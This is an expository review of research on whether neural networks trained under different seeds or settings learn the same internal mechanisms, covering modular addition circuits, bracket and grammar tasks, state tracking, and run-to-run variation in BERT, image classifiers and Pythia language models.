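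This does not work for 59, because 59 is prime. But a hidden unit can still respond to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. With frequency 17, the numbers around 0 are 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. The paper calls such a group an *approximate coset*. Each frequency favours a group of candidates that includes the correct answer, which is the only candidate that all the frequencies favour.

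The paper models the total score of an answer c as a sum over the network's frequencies f, where n is the modulus:

h(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n)

The correct answer scores m, the number of frequencies. If the frequencies are random, the correct answer beats every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59, and nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. The paper predicted that the number of frequencies in trained networks would also grow with the logarithm of the modulus. This pattern appeared in Clock-type and Pizza-type transformers and in simpler networks without attention, for both prime and composite moduli.

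The regularity is real, and a researcher who treated Clock and Pizza as unrelated might have missed it. But the abstraction captures it by omitting what the original dispute was about. The score h(c) is a sum of Clock scores, without the Pizza's factor for the distance between a and b. The paper accepts that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the same features. So at this stage both sides could be right, one about the abstract procedure and the other about how a network carries it out.

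### One disc

A second reply, largely from the same researchers, went further and rejected the lower-level difference too. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at the first hidden layer after attention. They started from the finding that the input to a unit there, before the ReLU, is close to

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where θ_a and θ_b are the positions of a and b on a circle and φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, this can be rewritten as

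(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

Every unit of that frequency then depends on the same two quantities, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all inputs they fill a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the units depend on four quantities, the sine and cosine of each angle. The inputs then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one angle gives a and the other gives b. A Clock would place the inputs on a single circle according to their sum, which neither case allows.

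Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation among units of the same frequency, and the inputs formed the same disc. The units in the Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, although Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on that distance as the mark of a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of one-layer networks. The distribution of the inputs that activated units most strongly was almost the same whether attention was constant or standard. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

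Unlike the other architectures, a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, forms a torus. The torus keeps (a, b) and (b, a) apart, whereas the disc sends them to the same point. Similarly, one of the two networks that computed x₁ + x₂ could still distinguish (3, 1) from (1, 3). Zhong and colleagues had also found that placing the embeddings side by side gave radically different results.

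Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as support for universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They argue that each network learns either the torus or a simplified version of it, since the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This is a weak sense of "the same", because a layer that encoded only a would also be a projection of the torus.

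A network can have a Pizza's disc but not a Pizza's gradients because the two groups measured different things. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described a hidden layer's values on the 3,481 real inputs, while Zhong and colleagues measured the output scores and the effect of small changes to the embeddings. A slightly changed embedding no longer stands for any number, so two networks that agree on every real input can still respond differently to such a change.

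The disc is good evidence against the original account, which held that the Clock network finishes adding the angles before its first hidden layer. It is weaker evidence that standard and constant attention lead to the same computation from start to finish. The claim that Clocks do not occur in practice also rests mainly on networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained with their own recipe, which used batches of 59 inputs. Zhong and colleagues had used the whole training set at every step.

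### Shuffling instead of adding

A similar dispute concerns *group multiplication*, which includes modular addition as a special case. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as adding a number modulo 59 or shuffling a deck of cards. For shuffles, the network must find the single shuffle that has the same effect as two given shuffles in a row.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* recounts the dispute, though it is not a neutral source. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks solve all such tasks by generalising the Clock. In their account, the network represents each operation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For modular addition these matrices are rotations, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on shuffles under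 the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. For example, all the shuffles that move the queen of hearts to the top of the deck form a coset. A network can identify the combined shuffle by placing it in enough of these sets, without multiplying any matrices. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied these networks again, looking for a unified account.

The two groups drew different conclusions from networks trained in the same way, so their disagreement is at least partly due to thin evidence. The explanations may be all that differed. The universality paper counts the coset circuits as support for its own view, because an exact coset is a special case of an approximate one. That would bring adding and shuffling under one description, but again by making the description more general, not by showing that the circuits match.

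### Why "some level" is not enough

We cannot settle such disputes by saying that two networks share an algorithm if they match at some level of description, with no level fixed in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proves that, under this definition, having the same algorithm amounts to having the same function.

They describe a network's circuit as a *causal model*, a set of variables together with rules that say how each depends on others. A simpler causal model is an *abstraction* of the circuit if its variables correspond to parts of the circuit and interventions in the circuit have matching effects in the simpler model. Take any two networks with the same outputs on a set of inputs. The theorem has three parts:

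1. The two circuits have abstractions that match exactly. The proof discards every internal variable and keeps only "input determines output".
2. A third network exists, with the same outputs, that has both circuits as abstractions. The proof runs the two circuits side by side and averages their results.
3. If each circuit contains at least one variable that has no effect on the output, there is a one-to-one translation between the circuits themselves. The proof relies on the fact that a single real number can encode a list of real numbers of any length, so one idle variable can hold a coded copy of the other circuit's entire state.

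The theorem matters because each of these constructions satisfies a definition that sounds reasonable, yet none would persuade a researcher that two networks work in the same way. To exclude them, the definition must fix the variables and limit the allowed translations. Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" only for a description at a chosen level. Their practical test for whether two networks share an interpretation allows only linear maps between hidden layers.

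Whether the theorem applies to Clock and Pizza depends on what we count as the output, a choice that comes before looking inside the networks. The theorem assumes identical outputs, but the two algorithms give the same answers with different scores, since only one has the factor for distance. If the output is the answer, the theorem applies and the networks match at some level. If the output is the full list of scores, the networks compute different functions.

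### What this does to a count of mechanisms

For networks that add modulo 59, the number of distinct mechanisms can be almost anything, depending on the level of description:

| Networks share a mechanism if they have the same... | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Answers | 1 |
| Abstract procedure (approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem) | 1, among the networks examined |
| Shape in the first hidden layer | 2 (disc and torus), or 1 if projections count as the same |
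| Pattern of gradients and scores | At least 3 (Clock, Pizza and the non-circular types) |
| Set of frequencies, for networks with three circles | 3,654 |

The last figure is the number of ways to choose three of the 29 available frequencies. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor modulo 59 relabels the numbers and turns one set of frequencies into another, but every sum still holds. Under the convention that networks differing only by such a relabelling are the same, the figure falls to 126 mechanisms.

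Claims about how often training leads to a given mechanism have the same problem, because the answer depends on how finely the mechanisms are described. Under a coarse description, 90% of seeds may share a mechanism, while under a finer description of the same networks, no two seeds do. Either finding is informative only if the description used could have given the opposite result.

Some descriptions are nevertheless more useful than others, because they support predictions. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus in both Clock-type and Pizza-type networks. The Pizza formula predicts something the more abstract description does not, namely which sums a network will get wrong after it loses all but one of its circles. Testing these predictions means training new networks or altering a trained one. Modular addition has no unfamiliar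 inputs on which two intact networks could give different answers, since all 3,481 inputs belong to the task and both networks get them right.

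## Networks that match on familiar inputs and follow different rules on new ones

Most tasks, unlike modular addition, have too many possible inputs to check, and networks that agree on all the familiar ones may disagree on others. If they do, they compute different functions. This may be because they follow different rules, or because they follow the same rule by different methods, one of which breaks down sooner. A network that follows a different rule gives the answers expected under that rule, while one whose method is breaking down makes more mistakes as the inputs get harder.

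Researchers have seen such disagreements among copies of the language model BERT that they fine-tuned on the same task. But when the training data is natural text, it is hard to list the rules that would fit it. With small artificial tasks, the experimenter can choose the rules in advance.

### Timing a pulse

*Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021), an early study of this kind, began with a recurrent network of two units and four weights. The network's activity starts at (1, 0), and the loss measures only how far the activity is from (0, 1) ten time units later. After training from 10,000 sets of random initial weights, some networks came to rest near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it and faded to zero. The loss is the same for all of these because it does not depend on anything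 after the tenth time unit.

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three harder tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and must wait the same interval before producing its own pulse. The trained networks gave the same output on the training intervals but kept time in different ways. One network used a single countdown for both waits. The first pulse started the countdown, and the second moved it back to an earlier point. When the interval was longer than any in training, the countdown ran out and the network produced its pulse before the second input pulse arrived. Another network used separate patterns of activity for the two waits, and its activity during the first wait was part of a repeating cycle.

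Turner and colleagues summarised each network as a small graph of its possible states and how pulses move it between them. Four types of graph accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. Activity on the training intervals alone partly predicted a network's type. The main confusion was between two types that differ only in what happens after the output pulse, which training leaves open.

The networks' solutions also depended on the design of their units. One type of solution that never occurred among the 400 plain recurrent networks was the most common among networks with gated units, which control how much of their past activity they keep. On a fourth task, which required weighing evidence according to context, the networks differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues conjecture that a task constrains the solution more if it requires an informative output at every moment rather than only at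 the end.

### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

The 270 bracket-classifying transformers of Li and colleagues offer a cleaner test, because two simple rules fit all the training data. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The *counting* rule accepts the string if

o(n) = c(n)

The *nesting* rule also requires that closing brackets never get ahead:

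o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The table adds a third rule, which accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket.

| String | Counting | Nesting | First symbol | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Accept | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `())())` | Reject | Reject | Accept | Training |
| `)))(()` | Reject | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Accept | New strings only |
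| `)(()` | Accept | Reject | Reject | New strings only |

The networks trained on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, each shown five times. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the same source. Li and colleagues then gave each network 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. They recorded the share it rejected, which would be 0% for a network that only compares the counts and 100% for one that checks nesting.

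The scores covered the whole range. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every new string, as the counting rule predicts. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, but only three rejected them all. When Li and colleagues compared the networks' outputs string by string, they found a counting cluster, a nesting cluster and a small third cluster. They conclude that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, rather than following it to some degree. The counting networks fit this conclusion better than the nesting networks, most of which only approximate their rule.

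The third cluster consists of 18 networks that judge new strings by the first symbol. They score about 55% because about 55% of the new strings begin with a closing bracket. From the score alone, they would look like networks that check nesting about half the time. They cannot be using the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it would wrongly accept about half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training and that the networks have learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. In support, Li and colleagues found that many single-layer networks that ended up counting had also scored about 55% at an earlier stage of training.

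Depth and weight decay had the most influence on which rule a network followed:

- With one layer, no network learned nesting. All 60 networks trained with weight decay counted, while 18 of the 30 trained without it used the first symbol on new strings.
- With two layers, most networks leaned towards nesting, and weight decay strengthened the tendency. At the strongest setting, all of them did.
- With three layers, the results varied most, and weight decay pushed them towards counting.

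So a preference for small weights does not consistently favour any one of these rules. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the simplest rule depends on the network. A direct test would measure how small the weights can be for each rule at each network depth.

Within a single configuration, changing only the random initial weights or only the random order of the data could still shift a network's score by more than 90 percentage points. The two had about equal influence. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference, but the type of network did matter. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, all scored above 60% when used in place of the transformer, and none learned to count.

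### Turning statements into questions

A longer line of research uses English grammar. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves an auxiliary (a helping verb such as *does*) to the front. Two rules give the right answer here. The *linear* rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the *hierarchical* rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. But for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

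Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers from scratch on artificial English with a 72-word vocabulary. All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. The networks also had to copy statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied only these. Some statements were *centre-embedded*, with a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above. Others were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end.

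Each version of the data had 50 runs with different seeds, and every run reached 100% accuracy on familiar questions. Questions where the rules diverge showed that none of the 50 networks trained without centre-embedded statements had learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule, even though copying a statement never requires choosing which auxiliary to move. Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to next-word prediction. In a right-branching sentence the verb closely follows its subject, so nearby words are enough to predict it, but in a centre-embedded sentence the network has to keep track of the subject across an interruption. On their account, this makes a tree-like representation useful, and the network then applies it to questions too.

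Results were similar on a second task, in which networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The verb should agree with *zebra*, not with the nearer noun, *peacocks*. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on new right-branching sentences of this kind. As the share rose to 50%, most came to follow the hierarchical rule.

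With mixtures of the two kinds of statement, some runs never settled. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured its instability by the *total variation*, the average change between consecutive tests:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Here Acc_t is the accuracy on the diverging questions at test t, and |T| is the number of tests. The stable runs all ended at 0% or 100% accuracy on these questions, whatever the mixture. In the unstable runs, accuracy on the diverging questions rose and fell repeatedly while accuracy on familiar questions stayed constant, so the rule that such a network appears to follow depends partly on when training stops.

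Variety in the data mattered as well. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 but varied how many sentence structures they contained. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks followed the hierarchical rule only on structures they had seen. Between about five and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. The same three patterns appeared when the data favoured the linear rule.

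A single network may implement both rules. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) removed selected attention heads from trained networks and found one subnetwork that follows the linear rule and another that follows the hierarchical rule. The two coexisted throughout training, even when the whole network mostly followed one rule. Adding examples that only the hierarchical rule fits made the separate subnetworks disappear. A small change in the balance between two coexisting subnetworks could switch the rule that the whole network follows, which would help explain the oscillating runs.

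Ahuja and colleagues also compared five training objectives. Only language modelling, which trains a network to predict every word from the words before it, consistently led to the hierarchical rule across their tasks. Qin and colleagues used that objective too, but none of their networks learned the hierarchical rule when trained without centre-embedded statements. Language modelling therefore favours the hierarchical rule only when the training data include suitable examples.

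### Averages that describe no network

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question task with 80 seeds per configuration and twice as many training steps. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, average accuracy on diverging questions jumped from near zero to about 80%. But individual networks fell into two groups, one at 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. Some networks followed the linear rule even when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical one.

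The distribution of scores depended on network size. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, the three-layer networks' scores clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and a few ended at 0%. Zhao and colleagues infer that the smaller networks lack the capacity for either rule. A score of 70% does not show what they do instead, just as the bracket networks' 55% did not reveal the first-symbol rule.

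An accuracy score can create two groups artificially, because it turns a slight preference for one auxiliary into a full success or a full failure. So Zhao and colleagues also measured loss, which changes gradually with the network's probabilities, on the diverging questions. The losses still had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution.

They also found two peaks in arithmetic scores. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, some networks mostly succeeded on the longer numbers while others mostly failed. Failing at long addition is not itself a second rule, unlike the linear rule for questions. The two groups may use different methods, or the same method with different reliability, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

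### Predicting the rule from familiar inputs

Li and colleagues examined attention in their bracket networks for signs of nesting, to see whether an observer could tell which rule a network would follow before showing it a new input. A transformer classifies a string at a marker placed after the last bracket, where each attention head spreads its weight over the earlier positions. Li and colleagues labeled a position a *violation* if closing brackets outnumbered opening brackets up to that point. They then looked for heads whose weights separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

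These heads came in two main types. *Violation-detecting* heads always give more weight to the violations. *Sign-matching* heads do so only if the final position is itself a violation, and otherwise favour positions without violations. No single-layer network had a head of either type, and none learned nesting.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head, so the method missed them. The networks in the nesting cluster therefore implement roughly the same rule in different ways. Some have violation-detecting heads, some have sign-matching heads, and some have neither.

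Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out networks. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random nesting network above a random non-nesting one, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

| Information used | Held-out networks with familiar settings | Held-out networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
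| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside a network is therefore most useful when its settings are new, and adds little when an observer already knows how earlier networks with the same settings turned out.

To test whether these heads implement nesting, Li and colleagues made every head spread its weight evenly over the string. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if the heads helped. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at it, so their attention had hindered nesting even though it predicted that a network would follow that rule. Altering one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

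This contrast depends on how Li and colleagues sorted the heads. It appeared when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings, where a quarter of the heads that had been sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations instead. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is the evidence an observer would use for prediction, the same change tended to reduce nesting for both types. So some networks contain a pattern that predicts nesting and interferes with it, but this does not hold for the predictive heads as a group.

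The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable on new ones. If so, ablating a component on familiar data may not reveal that the network relies on it for other data.

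They repeated the analysis on 79 networks trained to form questions, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. In these networks, the predictor was an attention head in the first three layers that attends strongly to the main auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new questions, and 85% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had one. Disabling these heads changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The heads therefore help predict which rule a network follows but have no detectable role in applying it, although other parts of the network could be compensating for their loss.

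### Two ways to keep track of a shuffle

In the bracket and question tasks, the networks followed different rules. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), led by a different Li, examines networks that follow the same rule in two ways. The network reads a list of shuffles, each rearranging the same few objects, and must give their current order after each shuffle. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120. The task is a useful model because many other problems that involve tracking a changing situation can be translated into shuffles of five objects.

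Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through four shuffles: swapping the first two, moving the first to the end, swapping the last two, and swapping the first two again. Applying the shuffles one at a time gives BAC, ACB, ABC and finally BAC. The trained networks each used one of two other algorithms, and none showed signs of working step by step.

The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring shuffles before applying them to anything. The first two shuffles together amount to swapping the last two objects. The third and fourth amount to moving the last object to the front. Combining these two results gives a single shuffle, which swaps the first two objects, so ABC becomes BAC. In a transformer, each layer can double the number of shuffles combined:

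1. At the start, each position holds its own shuffle.
2. After the first layer, it holds the combined effect of the last two shuffles.
3. After the second layer, it holds the combined effect of the last four, and after layer *l*, of the last 2^*l*.

Seven layers are therefore enough in principle for 100 shuffles, since 2⁷ is 128.

The *parity-associative algorithm* starts with a shortcut. Every shuffle is either odd or even, according to whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps to produce. The parity of the final order depends only on how many of the shuffles were odd:

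parity of the result = (number of odd shuffles) mod 2

In the example, the three swaps are odd and moving the first object to the end is even, so the result is odd and must be ACB, BAC or CBA. A network can count odd shuffles within a few layers, however long the list is. It then works out the rest of the answer by combining neighbours, much as the associative algorithm does.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned or trained language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on lists of 100 shuffles. They distinguished the algorithms mainly with *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, and *patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. For patching, they replaced the first shuffle in a list with one that led to a different final order. They then restored the original activations in one layer, from the beginning of the list up to a chosen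 position, and checked whether the model gave its original answer again.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the current order | Works on longer lists in each successive layer | The same |
| Probe for parity | Works only in the final layer, or never | Works from an early layer |
| Patching, where both answers have the same parity | The stretch that must be restored grows rapidly with depth | The same |
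| Patching, where the answers differ in parity | The same growth | After the early layers, only restoring the whole list brings back the full answer |
| Attention in early layers | No heads that single out odd shuffles | Some heads attend mainly to odd shuffles |

The probes and the patching tests always agreed about which group a network belonged to. Around the second layer of one parity-associative network for three objects, the probe assigned about a third of its probability to the correct order. This would be expected if the network already represented the parity, since three of the six orders have each parity. Li and colleagues caution that a network using one of the algorithms must show these signs, but showing them does not prove that the network uses exactly that algorithm.

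If both algorithms worked perfectly, they would give the same answers on lists of any length. But both types of network are accurate only up to roughly the training length and then decline sharply, with the associative networks usually remaining accurate for longer. In associative networks, accuracy on the order and on its parity begins to fall at the same length, whereas parity-associative networks start getting the order wrong while still getting its parity right. The parity-associative networks' mistakes on long lists therefore come from the second stage of their method and do not indicate a different rule. The two types also differ slightly on familiar lists, where the associative networks tend to learn faster and reach a lower loss.

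### Steering the choice with an earlier task

Both algorithms arose often. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between them, whether or not they had first trained on ordinary text. Pythia networks mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had first trained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Network size had little effect, but changing only the order of the training data could change the algorithm. Li and colleagues estimated these frequencies with a quick test, classifying the networks by their errors at different lengths after 10,000 training steps instead of waiting for the full results from probes and patching.

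Training a network on another task first could also determine which algorithm it learned. Networks that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even on Pythia networks that had already trained on text and would otherwise have favoured the associative algorithm.

To produce the opposite result, Li and colleagues generated artificial documents in which each word was a shuffle of three objects. Each document mixed a few hidden topics, and each topic made some shuffles more common than others. Untrained networks that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm. A second set of topics had the same effect, but documents of completely random shuffles had no effect. It is less clear why the topics work, since predicting the next word in these documents does not require combining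 shuffles.

Li and colleagues also failed to steer networks away from parity by starting with short lists, where they expected it to be less useful. They trained five GPT-2 networks on lists of 10 shuffles, then 25, 50 and 100. Two learned the associative algorithm, but three still learned the parity-associative one. After the 25-shuffle stage, all five gave perfect answers on lists of that length, but only the two associative networks could already handle 50 shuffles.

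## How far large pretrained models vary or converge

Most of the networks described so far were small and learned one artificial task from scratch. Developers usually *pretrain* large vision and language models on a broad collection of images or text, then often *fine-tune* them, which means training them further on a narrower task. Pretraining might determine most of what happens inside a network. If so, repeated runs would differ less than the sorters did.

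### Fine-tuned copies on unfamiliar data

An early test used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

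On new examples from the training source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A copy that scores 0% behaves exactly as the shortcut predicts, but even the best copy was far from mastering the grammar. The variation was concentrated in one of HANS's six main categories, and the copies performed fairly consistently on the other five.

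Results on HANS also depend on the training code. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) fine-tuned the standard-size BERT with two training programs. Average accuracy on familiar data was almost the same (83.7% and 84%), but on HANS it was 54% with one program and 69% with the other. The four smallest versions of BERT stayed within about two points of 50% on HANS and hardly varied between runs, so low variation can mean that every run fails in the same way.

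Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained from scratch on the ImageNet photo collection with different seeds. It also compared 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

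| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pretraining on more images raised accuracy on every test, but the copies still varied. The ResNet-50 copies differed most in their accuracy on pixelated images, and the BiT copies on images with altered contrast. A copy's accuracy on standard images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

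The same study fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training. The study also compared the calibration of two copies, meaning how closely their predicted probabilities matched how often patients had the disease. Their calibration was about equal on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the new one.

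Copies of the same network fine-tuned with different random seeds sometimes fall into two groups. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took networks that had learned to match images with captions and fine-tuned them to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. A transformer fine-tuned only on random squiggles reached a median accuracy above 95% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographed objects. But one of its five seeds did much worse on unfamiliar objects, as did two of five seeds of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters. These two set-ups generalised best, and they were the only ones that split in this way.

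### How much of the variation is noise

Some differences in accuracy between runs do not reflect the networks' quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best copy scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst on the 10,000 test images. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the copies that scored best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so most of their advantage was luck.

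The calculation behind this result separates two sources of variation. Let eᵢ be 1 if a copy gets test example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let εᵢ be the share of copies that get it wrong. With n test examples, the variance of the error rate between copies is

Var(error rate) = (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ_(i≠j) Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The first sum is what we would see if each example were a separate biased coin flip. It shrinks as the test set grows, because lucky and unlucky flips cancel. The second sum measures whether copies that fail on one example also tend to fail on others. If they do, some copies really are worse, and a larger test set will not remove the difference.

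Jordan estimates the real variation by subtracting the first sum from the measured variance and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1). On CIFAR-10, the measured standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points, and coin flips alone would give 0.145. That leaves a real standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, so almost all the variation was noise. Jordan's more precise estimate is 0.033 points.

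This argument does not account for the variation on unfamiliar data. When Jordan applied the same correction to 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the remaining standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the standard test images but 0.257 on a set of sketches. The pixelated images are an even clearer case. Average accuracy on these 50,000 images was 19.7%, so if chance alone decided whether each image was classified correctly, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or 0.18 percentage points. The standard deviation across the ResNet-50 copies was 2.4 points.

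Jordan does not know why real variation appears when the test data differ from the training data. Part of the reason may be that a model applies the same rule to many sentences. If one copy of BERT relies on word overlap and another does not, the first will fail on a whole class of sentences together, which makes the covariances large. Data similar to the training data contain few sentences on which the two copies' rules give different answers.

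The copies can have equal accuracy and still compute different functions, even on familiar data. In the underspecification study, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the standard ImageNet images on average, and two copies of BiT to 6%. On ObjectNet, the figures rose to 51% for ResNet-50 and 25% for BiT.

Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found that changing a single bit in the starting weights caused as much disagreement between runs as changing the whole seed. Jordan repeated their experiment and confirmed the effect, but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Fixing the main sources of randomness may therefore not be enough to reproduce a particular network.

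### Repeating the pretraining

Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained network share the same pretraining, so comparing them doesn't measure how much pretraining itself varies. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed the starting weights and how documents were grouped into training batches.

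Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. But the models often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − p_c)/(1 − p_c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models agree, and p_c is the share expected by chance. Agreement on two sets of science questions settled at a κ of about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Small models lack the information to answer many of the questions, so some of the disagreement may come from near-random answers.

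Agreement peaked early, at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. This may be because language models first learn how common each word is, which hardly depends on the seed, and only later learn to use context.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to read grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech and names, from the models' activations. The probes' accuracy rose at about the same stage of training for every seed and reached similar levels. They conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds. However, they trained a separate probe for each model, so similar scores show that similar amounts of information can be read from each model, not that the models arrange it in the same way.

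*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) looked at the arrangement more directly by mapping how a model's components respond to different patterns of text. Four seeds produced maps with the same large-scale structure, including a separate region for spacing characters. But this region developed differently across seeds. In two of them, some tokens split off from the main body of the map during training, and in the other two they did not. The source of the difference is unknown.

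Pretraining runs may also diverge more on particular skills than on average accuracy. Repeated pretraining takes a lot of compute, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute that takes less. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training it on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

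When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all runs scored at about the guessing level or better. Runs of a model three times as large were already consistent at 10%, but they split in the same way when the data contained fewer exam questions.

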